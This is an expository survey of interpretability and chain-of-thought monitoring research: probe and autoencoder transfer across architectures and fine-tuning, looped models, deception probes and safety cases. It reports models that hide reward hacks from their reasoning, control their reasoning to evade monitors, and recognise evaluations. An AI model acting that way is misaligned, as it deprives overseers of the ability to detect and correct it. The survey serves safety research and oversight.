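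Training can make a model mention less of its reasoning even when the architecture stays the same. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an experiment from the safety card of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In a small training run, separate from any production model, the training signal took the model's written thoughts into account. The model sometimes reward hacked, meaning it got a high score without doing the task as intended. The share of these hacks that went unmentioned in the thoughts rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end. In a comparable run where training no longer had access to the thoughts, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, so pressure on the thoughts probably caused the change.

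Researchers also measure chain-of-thought controllability, which is how well a model can change the form or content of its reasoning on request. A model with good control could leave out what a monitor looks for. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that reasoning models struggled to control their reasoning in this way. But Cheng found that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had strong control, which nobody had noticed because the benchmark did not exist when the model came out. It's unsafe to assume an untested model lacks this ability.

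Training can also make a chain of thought easier to monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. It requires no labels or monitor, so it does not teach the model to satisfy a particular monitor. They tested it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor for different reasons, such as training to write shorter chains of thought, and monitorability improved in all three. The objective alone would not rule out a private code, which could also be informative about the answer. The stronger evidence for monitorability is that monitors got better at predicting unsafe responses, including those of models whose reasoning nobody had degraded first.

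### The case of GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved OpenAI's forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, but also made less of its thinking visible. Fortune (2026) reported that the technique was recurrent depth. Gizmodo quotes safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt as calling this possibly "the single worst development" for AI safety so far.

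Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting confused. He said the depth of the computation graph in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Pachocki also co-wrote the 2025 paper with Korbak (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*).

Raschka considers it highly likely that Astra uses some form of looping, but points out that a model with twice as many ordinary layers would also fit this statement. The essay *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* guesses that Astra uses three or four loops. OpenAI never published GPT-4's architecture, so outsiders can't convert the ratio into a number of layers or compare that number with the bounds for Gemma. Engels and colleagues could calculate DiffusionGemma's depth and alter its internal states because they had access to the whole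 model.

#### How much a factor of two matters

If the statement is accurate, Astra lacks the kind of depth that recurrent networks or long latent chains of thought allow. The essay makes the same point with a criterion from the researcher Fabien Roger, under which a model relies mainly on text if no path of more than 100,000 serial operations bypasses words. Roger puts one pass of GPT-3 at about 400 operations, so 250 passes in a row would still meet the criterion. His figure is about four operations for each of GPT-3's 96 layers, so he must be counting whole matrix products as single operations. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count every round of addition, so the two counts are not comparable.

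Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, objects that such limits are far too generous. After consulting experts on circuit complexity, Irving concluded that a bound on depth is useful only if it is very low. In the example of the cups, each additional round doubles the number of swaps a model can combine, so a circuit with a depth in the hundreds can solve very large problems of this kind.

Measurements also suggest that doubling the depth could matter. The essay cites an estimate that a model needs only 1.3 times as many layers to double its no-CoT time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete without written reasoning. At that rate, doubling the layers would multiply the horizon by about six, because $1.3^{2.6}\approx2$ and $2^{2.6}\approx6$. This is probably too high for a looped model, since repeating the same weights should help less than adding new ones. The essay also acknowledges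 that the estimate is uncertain, because several other factors could explain the relationship between depth and time horizon in the models studied.

#### Lower monitorability and its causes

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra controls its chain of thought better and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI saw no evidence of messages concealed in ordinary-looking text, and thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The depth argument predicts this limit. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra violated security and safety restrictions less often than Sol, even though it was harder to monitor.

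The cause of the decline is disputed, and Raschka thinks the architecture did not contribute much. Astra needs fewer tokens than Sol to reach the same accuracy, but a more capable model may simply make fewer mistakes and have less to correct. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, uses 80% more tokens than Sol for similar results, and Raschka doubts that anyone considers Sol much less interpretable for that reason. Looping therefore isn't needed to explain shorter reasoning, but shorter reasoning could still be harmful, because Sol might also be harder to monitor than Luna. Raschka notes that Astra's system card associates the decline mostly with shorter, less informative reasoning.

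Pachocki agreed that monitorability was getting worse, but attributed the trend to causes that do not depend on architecture changes. Two months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gave some support to both sides. It examined two proxies, the ability to reason without text and control over the text:

| Factor | Proxy that it can increase |
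|---|---|
| Lower perplexity of the base model | Reasoning without text |
| Some changes in architecture | Reasoning without text |
| Reinforcement learning | Control over the text |
| Training on model-generated data | Control over the text |

OpenAI calls these proxies imperfect, and a model that can reason silently may still write its reasoning down. But together, the proxies led OpenAI to conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

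Perplexity matters here because the purpose of pretraining is to lower it. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that a base model's perplexity strongly correlates with how well its fine-tuned versions perform without a chain of thought. A plausible reason is that human texts often leave out the working. To predict the next word after "37 times 24 is", a model has to compute 888 within its layers, since the text contains no intermediate steps. Pretraining therefore rewards unwritten computation even in an ordinary transformer, and a better model can do more of it within the same depth limit.

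#### A depth that can change after training

Greenblatt was also concerned that Pachocki's statement would be true of a model whose number of loops is set low for now but could easily be increased. Developers can make an ordinary transformer deeper only by adding layers and training them.

Whether more loops help depends on the model. Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter research model, repeats a block of four layers, with two layers before it and two after. Its developers varied the number of loops during training, and it can run with 64 loops, or 260 layer applications. Raschka reports that its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, levelled off after about eight loops, while math and coding improved with more. According to the essay's literature summary, which an AI model compiled for the author, other looped models became unpredictable when they ran more loops than they had trained with.

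Larger models have so far used fewer loops. ByteDance's Ouro applies 48 layers four times, and the 20-billion-parameter Loopie uses two loops. Developers have an economic reason to keep the number small. In a September 2026 study that Raschka describes, running the middle half of a model's layers twice reduced the training computation needed to reach a given loss by an estimated 6.8% to 18%. Nanbeige's developers found that a third pass was not worth the extra computation. If these trade-offs hold at the largest scale, loop counts may stay low. But a monitorability test of a looped model applies only to the number of loops used in the test, so it has to be repeated if the developer raises that number.

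## Which regularities survive a change of model

A limit on depth holds for any weights, but probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders depend mostly on empirical regularities. Researchers test how far a regularity extends by changing one thing about a model, such as its architecture, random seed, size or later training, and checking whether the regularity remains.

The transformer architecture is not necessary for a regularity that also appears in another kind of model, and it is not sufficient for one that disappears when researchers retrain the same architecture. One clear case is enough for either conclusion, but we can't infer from either what an untested model will do. Suppose a tool has worked on all ten models tried. Even if those ten were a random sample from one population, the tool could still fail on 26% of that population, since ten successes in a row would then have a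 probability of $0.74^{10}\approx0.05$. A model with a new design may not belong to that population.

### Models without softmax attention

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried three interpretability tools on Mamba and RWKV, recurrent architectures that carry a fixed-size state from token to token instead of attending to all earlier positions. The closest comparison was between Mamba 2.8B and BTLM-3B, a transformer of similar size. Both had been trained on the same text collection, and the researchers fine-tuned both on the same chat data.

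Steering worked weakly in both models, changing the probability of a behavior by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM. It had little effect on sycophancy or refusal. Steering Mamba through its recurrent state, which a transformer doesn't have, also worked.

The probing test used models fine-tuned to answer wrongly whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt and correctly when "Alice" did. Probes were trained on easy Alice prompts, then tested on whether they found the right answer on hard Bob prompts. The score was the AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing would score 0.5. A probe based on the difference between class averages scored 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on BTLM, averaged over eleven tasks. In both models, it scored close to 0.5 on modular arithmetic and squaring.

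Paulo and colleagues found that the tuned lens also works on the recurrent models Mamba and RWKV. Like transformers, both models add layer outputs to a residual stream, normalize before each block and end with a linear unembedding. These results therefore show that softmax attention isn't necessary for the tools to work, but not whether the shared features are necessary. Paulo and colleagues didn't test any tools for finding circuits.

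Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared features and one circuit. They used Pythia 160M and Mamba 130M, which have the same tokenizer, training text and stream width, and trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 latents after every layer of each. For each Pythia latent, they found the latent in the other model whose activations over a million tokens correlated with it most:

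| Pythia 160M compared with | What differs | Average best correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Itself | Autoencoder seed | 0.81 |
| Another Pythia 160M | Autoencoder and model training | 0.76 |
| Mamba 130M | Autoencoder, model training and architecture | 0.74 |

Changing the architecture lowered the match between latents only slightly more than changing the seed did, although individual neurons showed almost no match between Pythia and Mamba. The best-matched latents mostly responded to single tokens, while more complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Heap and colleagues found such single-token latents in random transformers too. None of these comparisons used a random model, so some of the agreement may come from the text and the tokenizer.

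The induction circuit continues the pattern "A B … A" with "B". In a transformer, one head records at each position which token came before it, and a later head uses this record to attend from the second A to B. Mamba has no heads, but Wang and colleagues found the same algorithm by patching its recurrent states. A short convolution, which mixes a few neighboring tokens, combines A and B, and layer 17 writes the pair into its state one token after B, so a researcher who patched only the update at B, by analogy with a transformer, would miss this write.

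### Hybrid, looped and diffusion models

Many recent models mix the two kinds of layer. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) studies hybrids with one softmax layer for every few linear-attention layers, such as Qwen3.5 and Granite-4.0-H. Removing the earliest linear layer reduced retrieval accuracy to at most 0.05, even with every softmax layer intact. Deleting an early layer can disrupt everything after it, so a more specific result is that transplanting the recurrent state of another block of linear layers redirected what the model retrieved. In two other hybrids, *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that steering worked mainly through self-attention. An attention map of a hybrid may therefore show where the model retrieves information, but not how it determined what to retrieve.

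There is less evidence about looped models. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) applies five kinds of analysis to eight of them and describes the field as still in its infancy. *Inside the Loop* (2026) adapts the logit lens to small looped transformers by stopping the loop early. But the results may depend on which lens is used. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) cites an earlier study in which two lenses disagreed systematically about Huginn's recurrent states. Looped models can also respond differently to interventions. In *From Growing to Looping* (2026), swapping a single layer did considerably more damage to a model that ran four layers six times than to the other models tested.

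Researchers have also applied sparse autoencoders to diffusion language models, as in *DLM-Scope* (2026). A tool can work on these models, but its results may need a different interpretation. If a diffusion model revises a whole passage together, a probe that finds the topic of the next sentence may be detecting information from that sentence itself, whereas under a causal mask it could only be detecting a prediction.

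### New seeds

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 Medium models with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds. They recorded every neuron's activations over 100 million tokens and found its highest correlation with any neuron in the other models. They then subtracted the highest correlation with randomly rotated neurons, which estimates the agreement expected by chance. Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) had an excess above 0.5. The share was similar in Pythia 160M but higher, at 4.16%, in GPT-2 Small.

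The shared neurons usually had clear interpretations, such as responding to a particular letter or to medical text. A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), found that more than 80% of shared neurons remained shared at later checkpoints, and that ablating them significantly increased the loss. A few neuron-level findings therefore carry over between models, but most neurons have no counterpart even in a model with the same architecture and training data.

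Features seem to recur more reliably than neurons, since their average match between Pythia seeds was 0.76. That figure is not directly comparable with the one for neurons, though, because the feature comparison picked the best match from about 295,000 latents and did not subtract a chance level. Dictionaries also vary with their own seeds, which makes a missing feature hard to interpret.

### Larger models

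Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. As vision and language models grow, they increasingly agree on which things are similar. One test gives images to a vision model and their captions to a language model, then counts how many of each item's $k$ nearest neighbors are the same in both:

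$$s=\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\mathcal N_k^A(i)\cap\mathcal N_k^B(i)\big|.$$

Here $\mathcal N_k^A(i)$ is the set of neighbors of item $i$ in model $A$, and $n$ is the number of items.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that model size can inflate such scores. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure that compares the geometry of all items at once, has a chance level of order $d/n$, so wider models score higher even if their representations are unrelated. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, which favors deeper models because they have more pairs. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of images and captions and measured the scores that arose by chance.

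Across 204 pairs of models, the correlation with the language model's ability then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA but stayed near 0.85 for neighbor overlap. With ten neighbors and 1,024 items, chance overlap is about 1%, regardless of model width. The paper concludes that models converge on local neighborhoods but not on global geometry.

Others dispute both parts of this conclusion. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that vision and language models often no longer agreed on an item's nearest neighbor in much larger collections. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found agreement on some global relations as well, but much less on exact distances.

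In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the conflict to differences in method. In a larger collection, an item's ten nearest neighbors lie closer to it, so the test becomes more demanding. The correction for chance can also create a misleading trend when it is applied to a maximum over layers. For the LLaMA-1 models, it changed the correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85, but when Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers, the trend with language-model size kept its sign. They consider global convergence an open question.

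Even perfect neighbor overlap between two models does not guarantee that a linear probe that works on one will have an exact counterpart in the other. Suppose one model places seven quantities at equal distances along a line, and another places them at equal distances around half a circle. Every item has the same neighbors in both models, but no linear map turns one arrangement into the other. A linear probe can therefore recover the quantity exactly from the line but not from the half circle.

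Direct transfer tests are therefore more useful. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fitted a linear map between the unembeddings of Llama 3 models and used it to transfer steering vectors from the 1B and 3B models to the 8B model, where they had similar effects in most cases. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) similarly transferred vectors from a small Gemma model to a larger one. Both methods need access to the target model to fit the map. Success within one model family is also limited evidence about other families.

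A better-fitting map between two models' activations doesn't guarantee better probe transfer. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) moved probes between model families. Flexible maps matched the activations more closely than rotations did, but the probes transferred with them were less accurate.

### After fine-tuning

A model trained from scratch can store the same features as another model in rotated coordinates, but a fine-tuned model starts with its base model's coordinates. Researchers can therefore apply a probe trained on the base model to its fine-tuned versions without fitting a map between their coordinates.

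Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a model trained on the reasoning of a stronger one. The direction between safe and unsafe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC on XSTest, a set of prompts in which safe requests also contain alarming words, changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

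A calculation shows why the rotation had so little effect. If two classes are normally distributed and their means are three standard deviations apart along the probe, the AUC is 0.983. Rotating the difference between the means by 30 degrees reduces the separation along the probe to $3\cos30^\circ\approx2.6$, and the AUC falls only to 0.967. However, a probe that transfers can still be flawed. On a second set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful.

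Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found many more failures. He froze probes trained on two chat models and tested them after twelve kinds of update. Rounding the weights or activations reduced the AUC by 0.05 or more in at most 3.3% of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small additional matrices, did so in 43%, and LoRA on a model with four-bit weights in 54%. The failure rate also depended on what the probe detected:

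| Probe | Cases with an AUC drop of at least 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Personal information | 57.1% |
| Harmful requests | 35.9% |
| High-stakes situations | 21.0% |
| Safe versus unsafe prompts in XSTest | 7.9% |

The last row uses the same prompts as Tsatsos, and the two studies roughly agree on them. But *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that probes on XSTest lost accuracy after fine-tuning on refusals, so the choice of prompts is not the full explanation.

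In Duan's tests, retraining the probes recovered most of the loss. The models still encoded the information, but along a different direction. Realigning the activations, which requires no labeled examples, repaired all 111 cases that needed it.

Post-training can preserve one direction and replace another in the same model. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, took a truthfulness direction from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. On the instruct version, it classified statements about as accurately as that model's own direction and steered its answers about as well. They then tried the same with refusal, removing a direction to stop the instruct model from refusing harmful requests or adding it to make the model refuse harmless ones:

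| Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after removal | Harmless requests refused after addition |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct model | 1% | 100% |
| Intermediate fine-tuned model | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

A likely reason is that the base model had already learned to distinguish true statements from false ones, while post-training specifically teaches refusal. The result is compatible with the transfer of probes for harmful requests, because a model can detect harm using one direction and trigger refusal using another.

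Dictionaries also transfer unevenly from base models to chat models. Tsatsos cites a study by Kissane and colleagues in which an autoencoder trained on the base version of Mistral 7B preserved 98.85% of the chat model's predictive performance, compared with 99.01% for one trained on the chat model. On Gemma 2B, the base autoencoder reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues found in *Feature Drift* that even when reconstruction works, the same features become active in different contexts or with different strengths after chat tuning. An explanation of a feature written for the base model may therefore be wrong for the chat model, even though the feature still helps reconstruct the chat model's activations.

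The evidence on reinforcement learning is weaker. Tsatsos examined some checkpoints trained only with reinforcement learning, but their activations were too similar to the base model's (cosine similarity of at least 0.9998) to show whether a probe still works after the model changes substantially. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors for mathematics. Vectors trained on the instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B improved the base version only 28% as much as the base version's own vectors did.

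In another experiment, *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed an Olmo 3 7B model through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. The model's recall of information from the prompt fell from 59% to 51%, while a probe showed no clear trend. But the researchers refitted the probe as training progressed, so this doesn't show that a frozen probe would have kept working. Much longer reinforcement learning could change a model's activations far more than these tests did.

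## What interpretability findings can support in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks the main claim into smaller claims that people can test. For a language model, the main claim might be "this model will not cause a catastrophe while it writes code inside our company". A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe (an inability argument), that safeguards would stop it if it tried (a control argument), or that it would not try (a trustworthiness argument).

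*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) proposes a two-part safety case for models approaching dangerous levels of capability, where inability arguments become insufficient. The developer shows that the model lacks dangerous capabilities when it can't write out its reasoning, and that a monitor would detect any dangerous capability that written reasoning makes possible. The depth limit gives some support to the first claim, but both claims need tests on the actual model.

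An interpretability finding can support a safety case only with further premises. For example, a probe's accuracy is measured on one model and one set of texts. To conclude from it that we would notice if the model deceived us, we also have to assume that the result holds for other texts, and often for another model.

### The assumptions behind each tool

Some tools combine an exact calculation with a less certain interpretation, so the table lists these separately.

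| Tool | What has to be true | Kind of claim | Change that calls for a new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | The concept keeps its direction and its range of scores wherever we use the probe | Empirical regularity | Fine-tuning, a new model, much longer conversations |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations are sums of a few fixed directions, and the dictionary contains the one we need | Empirical regularity | Retraining the model, new kinds of text |
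| Logit attribution as arithmetic | The final vector is the sum of the components' outputs | Exact property | A design that replaces plain addition |
| Logit attribution as a forecast | Removing a component lowers the logit by that component's share | Empirical regularity, often false | Any change of weights |
| Attention map as arithmetic | The head averages its inputs with these weights | Exact property | Replacing softmax attention with a recurrent layer |
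| Attention map as an explanation | Tokens with large weights contribute most | Empirical regularity, often false | Any change of weights |
| Learned verbalizer | The words describe the activation and have their usual meanings | Empirical regularity | Retraining the verbalizer or the model it describes |
| Chain of thought as a bottleneck | Chains of computation longer than the layers allow pass through a token | Exact property | Feeding hidden states back into the model |
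| Chain of thought as an explanation | The text states the reasoning behind the action | Empirical regularity | Reinforcement learning, a more capable model, more loops |

A learned verbalizer is a language model that describes another model's activations in words. In a natural language autoencoder, a 2026 method by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a decoder rebuilds the activation from this description. Sheffield and colleagues do not count such text as an interpretable step if training has strongly optimized it to encode activations.

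As with the shuffled vocabulary, the verbalizer and the decoder could share a private code, and the reconstruction would be just as accurate as with plain English. A verbalizer that starts out as an ordinary language model is less likely to develop such a code, but a good reconstruction score can't rule it out. Researchers can also change a known detail, such as the city named in a prompt, and check whether the description changes to match. This test works only when researchers know the right answer, and they don't know a model's hidden goals.

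### A deception probe for the next model

Suppose a developer has trained a linear probe on a model called A. Half of the training prompts told A to answer honestly, and the other half told it to lie. The developer set the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of honest answers, and on new prompts of the same kind it catches 75% of the lies. The developer has since fine-tuned A into a more capable model, B, and wants B's safety case to state that the probe will catch 75% of B's lies too. This requires several premises:

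| Premise | Kind of claim | Status for model B |
|---|---|---|
| The vector at each position depends only on the text so far | Exact property | Holds if B has a causal mask |
| Different texts leave different vectors | Generic property | Holds in exact arithmetic for almost all weights, if the theorem covers B's design |
| Some linear probe on B's final vector matches the probe on A's | Conditional property | Not guaranteed, because the theorem requires A and B to make identical predictions |
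| Lies and honest answers differ along nearly the same direction as in A | Empirical regularity | Needs a test with lies and honest answers |
| The scores have the same range as in A | Empirical regularity | Needs a test, but honest answers are enough |
| The probe responds to lying and not to something that accompanied it in training | Empirical regularity | Needs varied tests |
| Lies told on instruction resemble lies the model would tell for its own reasons | Empirical regularity | Hard to test |

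The proved premises contribute little. The causal mask only ensures that a high score doesn't come from words B hasn't written yet. Even if B's state retains the whole text, a linear probe may not be able to predict from that state whether B will lie. The theorem behind the conditional property does not apply, because the developer trained B to behave differently from A.

The premises about direction and range can fail in different ways. Suppose the probe's scores in A are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around 0 for honest answers and around 3 for lies. The threshold is then about 2.33. If the developer keeps this threshold for B, small changes have large effects:

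| Model | AUC | Honest answers flagged | Lies caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.983 | 1% | 75% |
| B, with the direction turned by 30 degrees | 0.967 | 1% | 61% |
| B, with all scores lower by 1 | 0.983 | 0.04% | 37% |
| B, with all scores higher by 1 | 0.983 | 9% | 95% |

The AUC hardly changes in any of these cases, because it measures only how well the scores rank lies above honest answers. If a transfer study reports only the AUC, readers could miss the loss of half the detections. The developer can easily repair a shift by collecting many honest answers from B and setting the threshold where it flags 1% of them. Correcting a rotated direction requires refitting the probe or realigning the activations, which worked well in Duan's tests.

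The weakest premise is that instructed lies resemble lies the model would tell for its own reasons. A prompt that instructs the model to lie mentions lying, so the probe may detect the instruction instead of the lie. To test the premise directly, the developer would need confirmed cases of B lying for its own reasons, which are what the probe is meant to find. Refitting the probe on B's instructed lies doesn't solve this problem, which already existed in A.

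Researchers can narrow this gap with model organisms, which are models deliberately given a hidden flaw. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) calls a model organism realistic if it is at least as hard to audit as current production models and behaves as we would expect from plausible causes of misalignment. Training that rewards cheating is one such cause. A probe that catches lies by several model organisms absent from its training data is better evidence than one that catches only lies that models were instructed to tell.

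Suppose every premise holds and B lies in one answer out of a thousand. Among a million answers, the probe catches 750 of the 1,000 lies and flags 9,990 honest answers. Only 7% of the flagged answers are lies, so the developer needs a second check to identify them. The probe can therefore support a control argument, in which it directs reviewers to suspicious answers. It gives much less support to the claim that B doesn't lie, since it misses a quarter of the lies.

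Anthropic argued that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a specified scope, according to the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. A probe could come with a similar scope. Duan's results suggest that the scope could include rounded versions of A, for which failures were rare, but not fine-tuned versions such as B.

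### The objection from universality

An exact property holds for every setting of the weights, including those of a model that someone has trained to deceive. It seems to follow that exact properties are worthless in a safety case. In terms of probability, evidence $E$ changes the odds that a model is unsafe according to

$$\frac{P(\text{unsafe}\mid E)}{P(\text{safe}\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid\text{unsafe})}{P(E\mid\text{safe})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{unsafe})}{P(\text{safe})}.$$

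If $E$ is an exact property of the architecture, both probabilities in the middle fraction are 1, so the odds stay the same. For a generic property, the fraction is very close to 1 unless training drives the weights toward the exceptional ones.

Reviewers can test a safety argument based on interpretability findings by imagining that the model has been replaced with a deceptive one of the same architecture, then going through the argument again. If every step still holds, the argument gives no evidence that the original model is safe.

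An exact property of the architecture can still prove safety directly if it means no weights could produce the harm. Suppose a bank wants a model to approve or reject loans without using the applicant's name. The name appears only at the start of a long file, and the model answers with a single token. With the earlier design of 36 layers and 128-token windows, a name more than 4,573 tokens back can't affect the answer, however the bank trained the model. But such cases are narrow. An architecture that can produce honest answers can also produce deceptive ones with different weights, so none of its exact properties rules out deception.

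The better reply to the objection is that exact properties help us weigh other evidence. Suppose coordinate 417 of the stream was large whenever model A recognized a harmful request, but stays small on such requests in a separately trained successor. This observation is about as likely if the successor recognizes harmful requests as if it doesn't, because rotating the stream can make the coordinate small without changing the model's behavior. A developer who knows the theorem can therefore avoid wrongly inferring from the coordinate that the successor no longer recognizes harmful requests, even though the theorem is equally true of safe and unsafe models.

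Exact properties also limit what a monitor can miss. For example, the depth limit means that if a plan needs more consecutive steps than the layers can perform, the model has to carry it through written tokens. Developers therefore know to monitor and log those tokens, though the limit doesn't make them readable.

Whether a property is exact or empirical also determines when evidence about it needs rechecking. An exact property holds until the developer changes the model's equations, so a record of design changes is enough to track it. An empirical regularity can fail after any further training. For example, a developer who switches from Adam to Muon can still rely on prefix invariance but needs to retest any monitor that tracks outlier coordinates. A safety case could list, next to each piece of evidence, the changes that could invalidate it, so that reviewers know what to repeat for a new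 model.

### Amodei and Nanda on reliability

People disagree about how much interpretability could eventually contribute. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei compares the goal to an MRI scan that has a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He argues that behavior is unreliable evidence about deception, much as asking people whether they are terrorists is an unreliable way to find them. He would "bet strongly" that such a scan will exist within five to ten years, and says Anthropic aims to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

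He bases this optimism on recent progress. Anthropic had traced how a model gets from Dallas to Texas to Austin when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. In an audit exercise, a red team gave a model a hidden flaw, and several blue teams identified it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

These results are good evidence that the tools can find problems, but weaker evidence that they can show a model has none. The blue teams knew there was a flaw to find, while a developer examining a normal model does not know whether there is one. Amodei estimates that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, of which 30 million would be at most 3%.

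In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, Neel Nanda (2025) writes that he no longer regards interpretability as the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He thinks people who still hold that view recognize the flaws of behavioral tests but overlook equally serious flaws in interpretability. Superposition and errors in the best tools prevent very confident conclusions, even about a model that isn't deceptive. Proving that a model contains no deception circuit is especially hard, because researchers can't know whether they missed one.

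One commenter suggested running only the part of the model that researchers understand, so that if they understood 99.9% of it, they could leave out the remaining 0.1%, where a deception circuit might be. Another replied that no published explanation accounts for more than about 20% to 50% of even the small part of a model it tries to explain. Sparse autoencoders have a further problem, because the exact numerical values of their latents can carry information that verbal explanations leave out.

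Nanda and Amodei disagree less than the titles of their posts suggest, and both want more interpretability research. Nanda later edited his post because Amodei had not explicitly called interpretability the only reliable path. Nanda also doubts that any current method will be highly reliable against superintelligence, though he admits that he can't predict what large numbers of AI researchers might discover. He recommends combining several imperfect methods, including interpretability, whose errors differ from those of the others.

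A portfolio of methods helps less the more their errors overlap. If a probe and a chain-of-thought monitor each miss 10% of dangerous actions, together they miss 1% if their errors are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same actions. Three independent methods with the same miss rate would catch 99.9%, the figure Nanda tentatively suggests for high reliability. But a probe and a monitor could easily miss the same actions if developers tuned both on the same set of lies that models were instructed to tell.

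A change in architecture can also make one part of the portfolio stop working. An AI control researcher commented that chain-of-thought monitoring may not work on the models that matter most, because they may reason in hidden states. Probes might still work on such models, but nobody could assume that a probe built for an earlier architecture would.

Nanda has the stronger case about proving that a problem is absent, because sparse autoencoders miss some rare features and backup components can mask the effect of an ablation. Amodei's audit exercise is consistent with this, since a method that often misses problems can still find many of them.

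In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explains that his team at Google DeepMind now judges methods by how well they perform on measurable tasks related to safety, instead of aiming for a complete understanding of a model. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he calls himself "a big convert to probes", which he describes as simple and boring but effective.

### Internal evidence in risk reports

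One example behind this change was Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet, where simple activation steering was more effective than complex methods. A model with evaluation awareness recognizes when it is being tested, and may behave better as a result. Researchers can look for the direction that represents "this is a test", suppress it, and see whether behavior gets worse. As a control, they can suppress random directions of the same size.

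If behavior gets worse only when researchers suppress the test direction, the original test results made the model look safer than it is. If nothing changes, the evidence that those results were accurate is weaker, because the model may still recognize tests in some other way that the steering did not affect.

Anthropic has published a series of reports that resemble safety cases. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., October 2025) rated the risk from misaligned actions as very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic later wrote a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and showed METR an unredacted version. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the report generally presented the evidence clearly, though some parts needed more analysis. The rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings then rose from "very low" to "low" in a report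 covering February to July, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its misalignment argument into eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behavior is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The report gives four kinds of support for the latter: experience with earlier Anthropic models, experience with adversarially designed training, the specific training of the current models, and an alignment assessment.

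Internal evidence about a model fits best in the alignment assessment. Appealing to earlier models has the same weakness as moving a probe from A to B, because both rely on an empirical regularity. Anthropic acknowledges that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale, and that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The safety case therefore rests mainly on the models' limited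 capabilities, and this support weakens as models become more capable.

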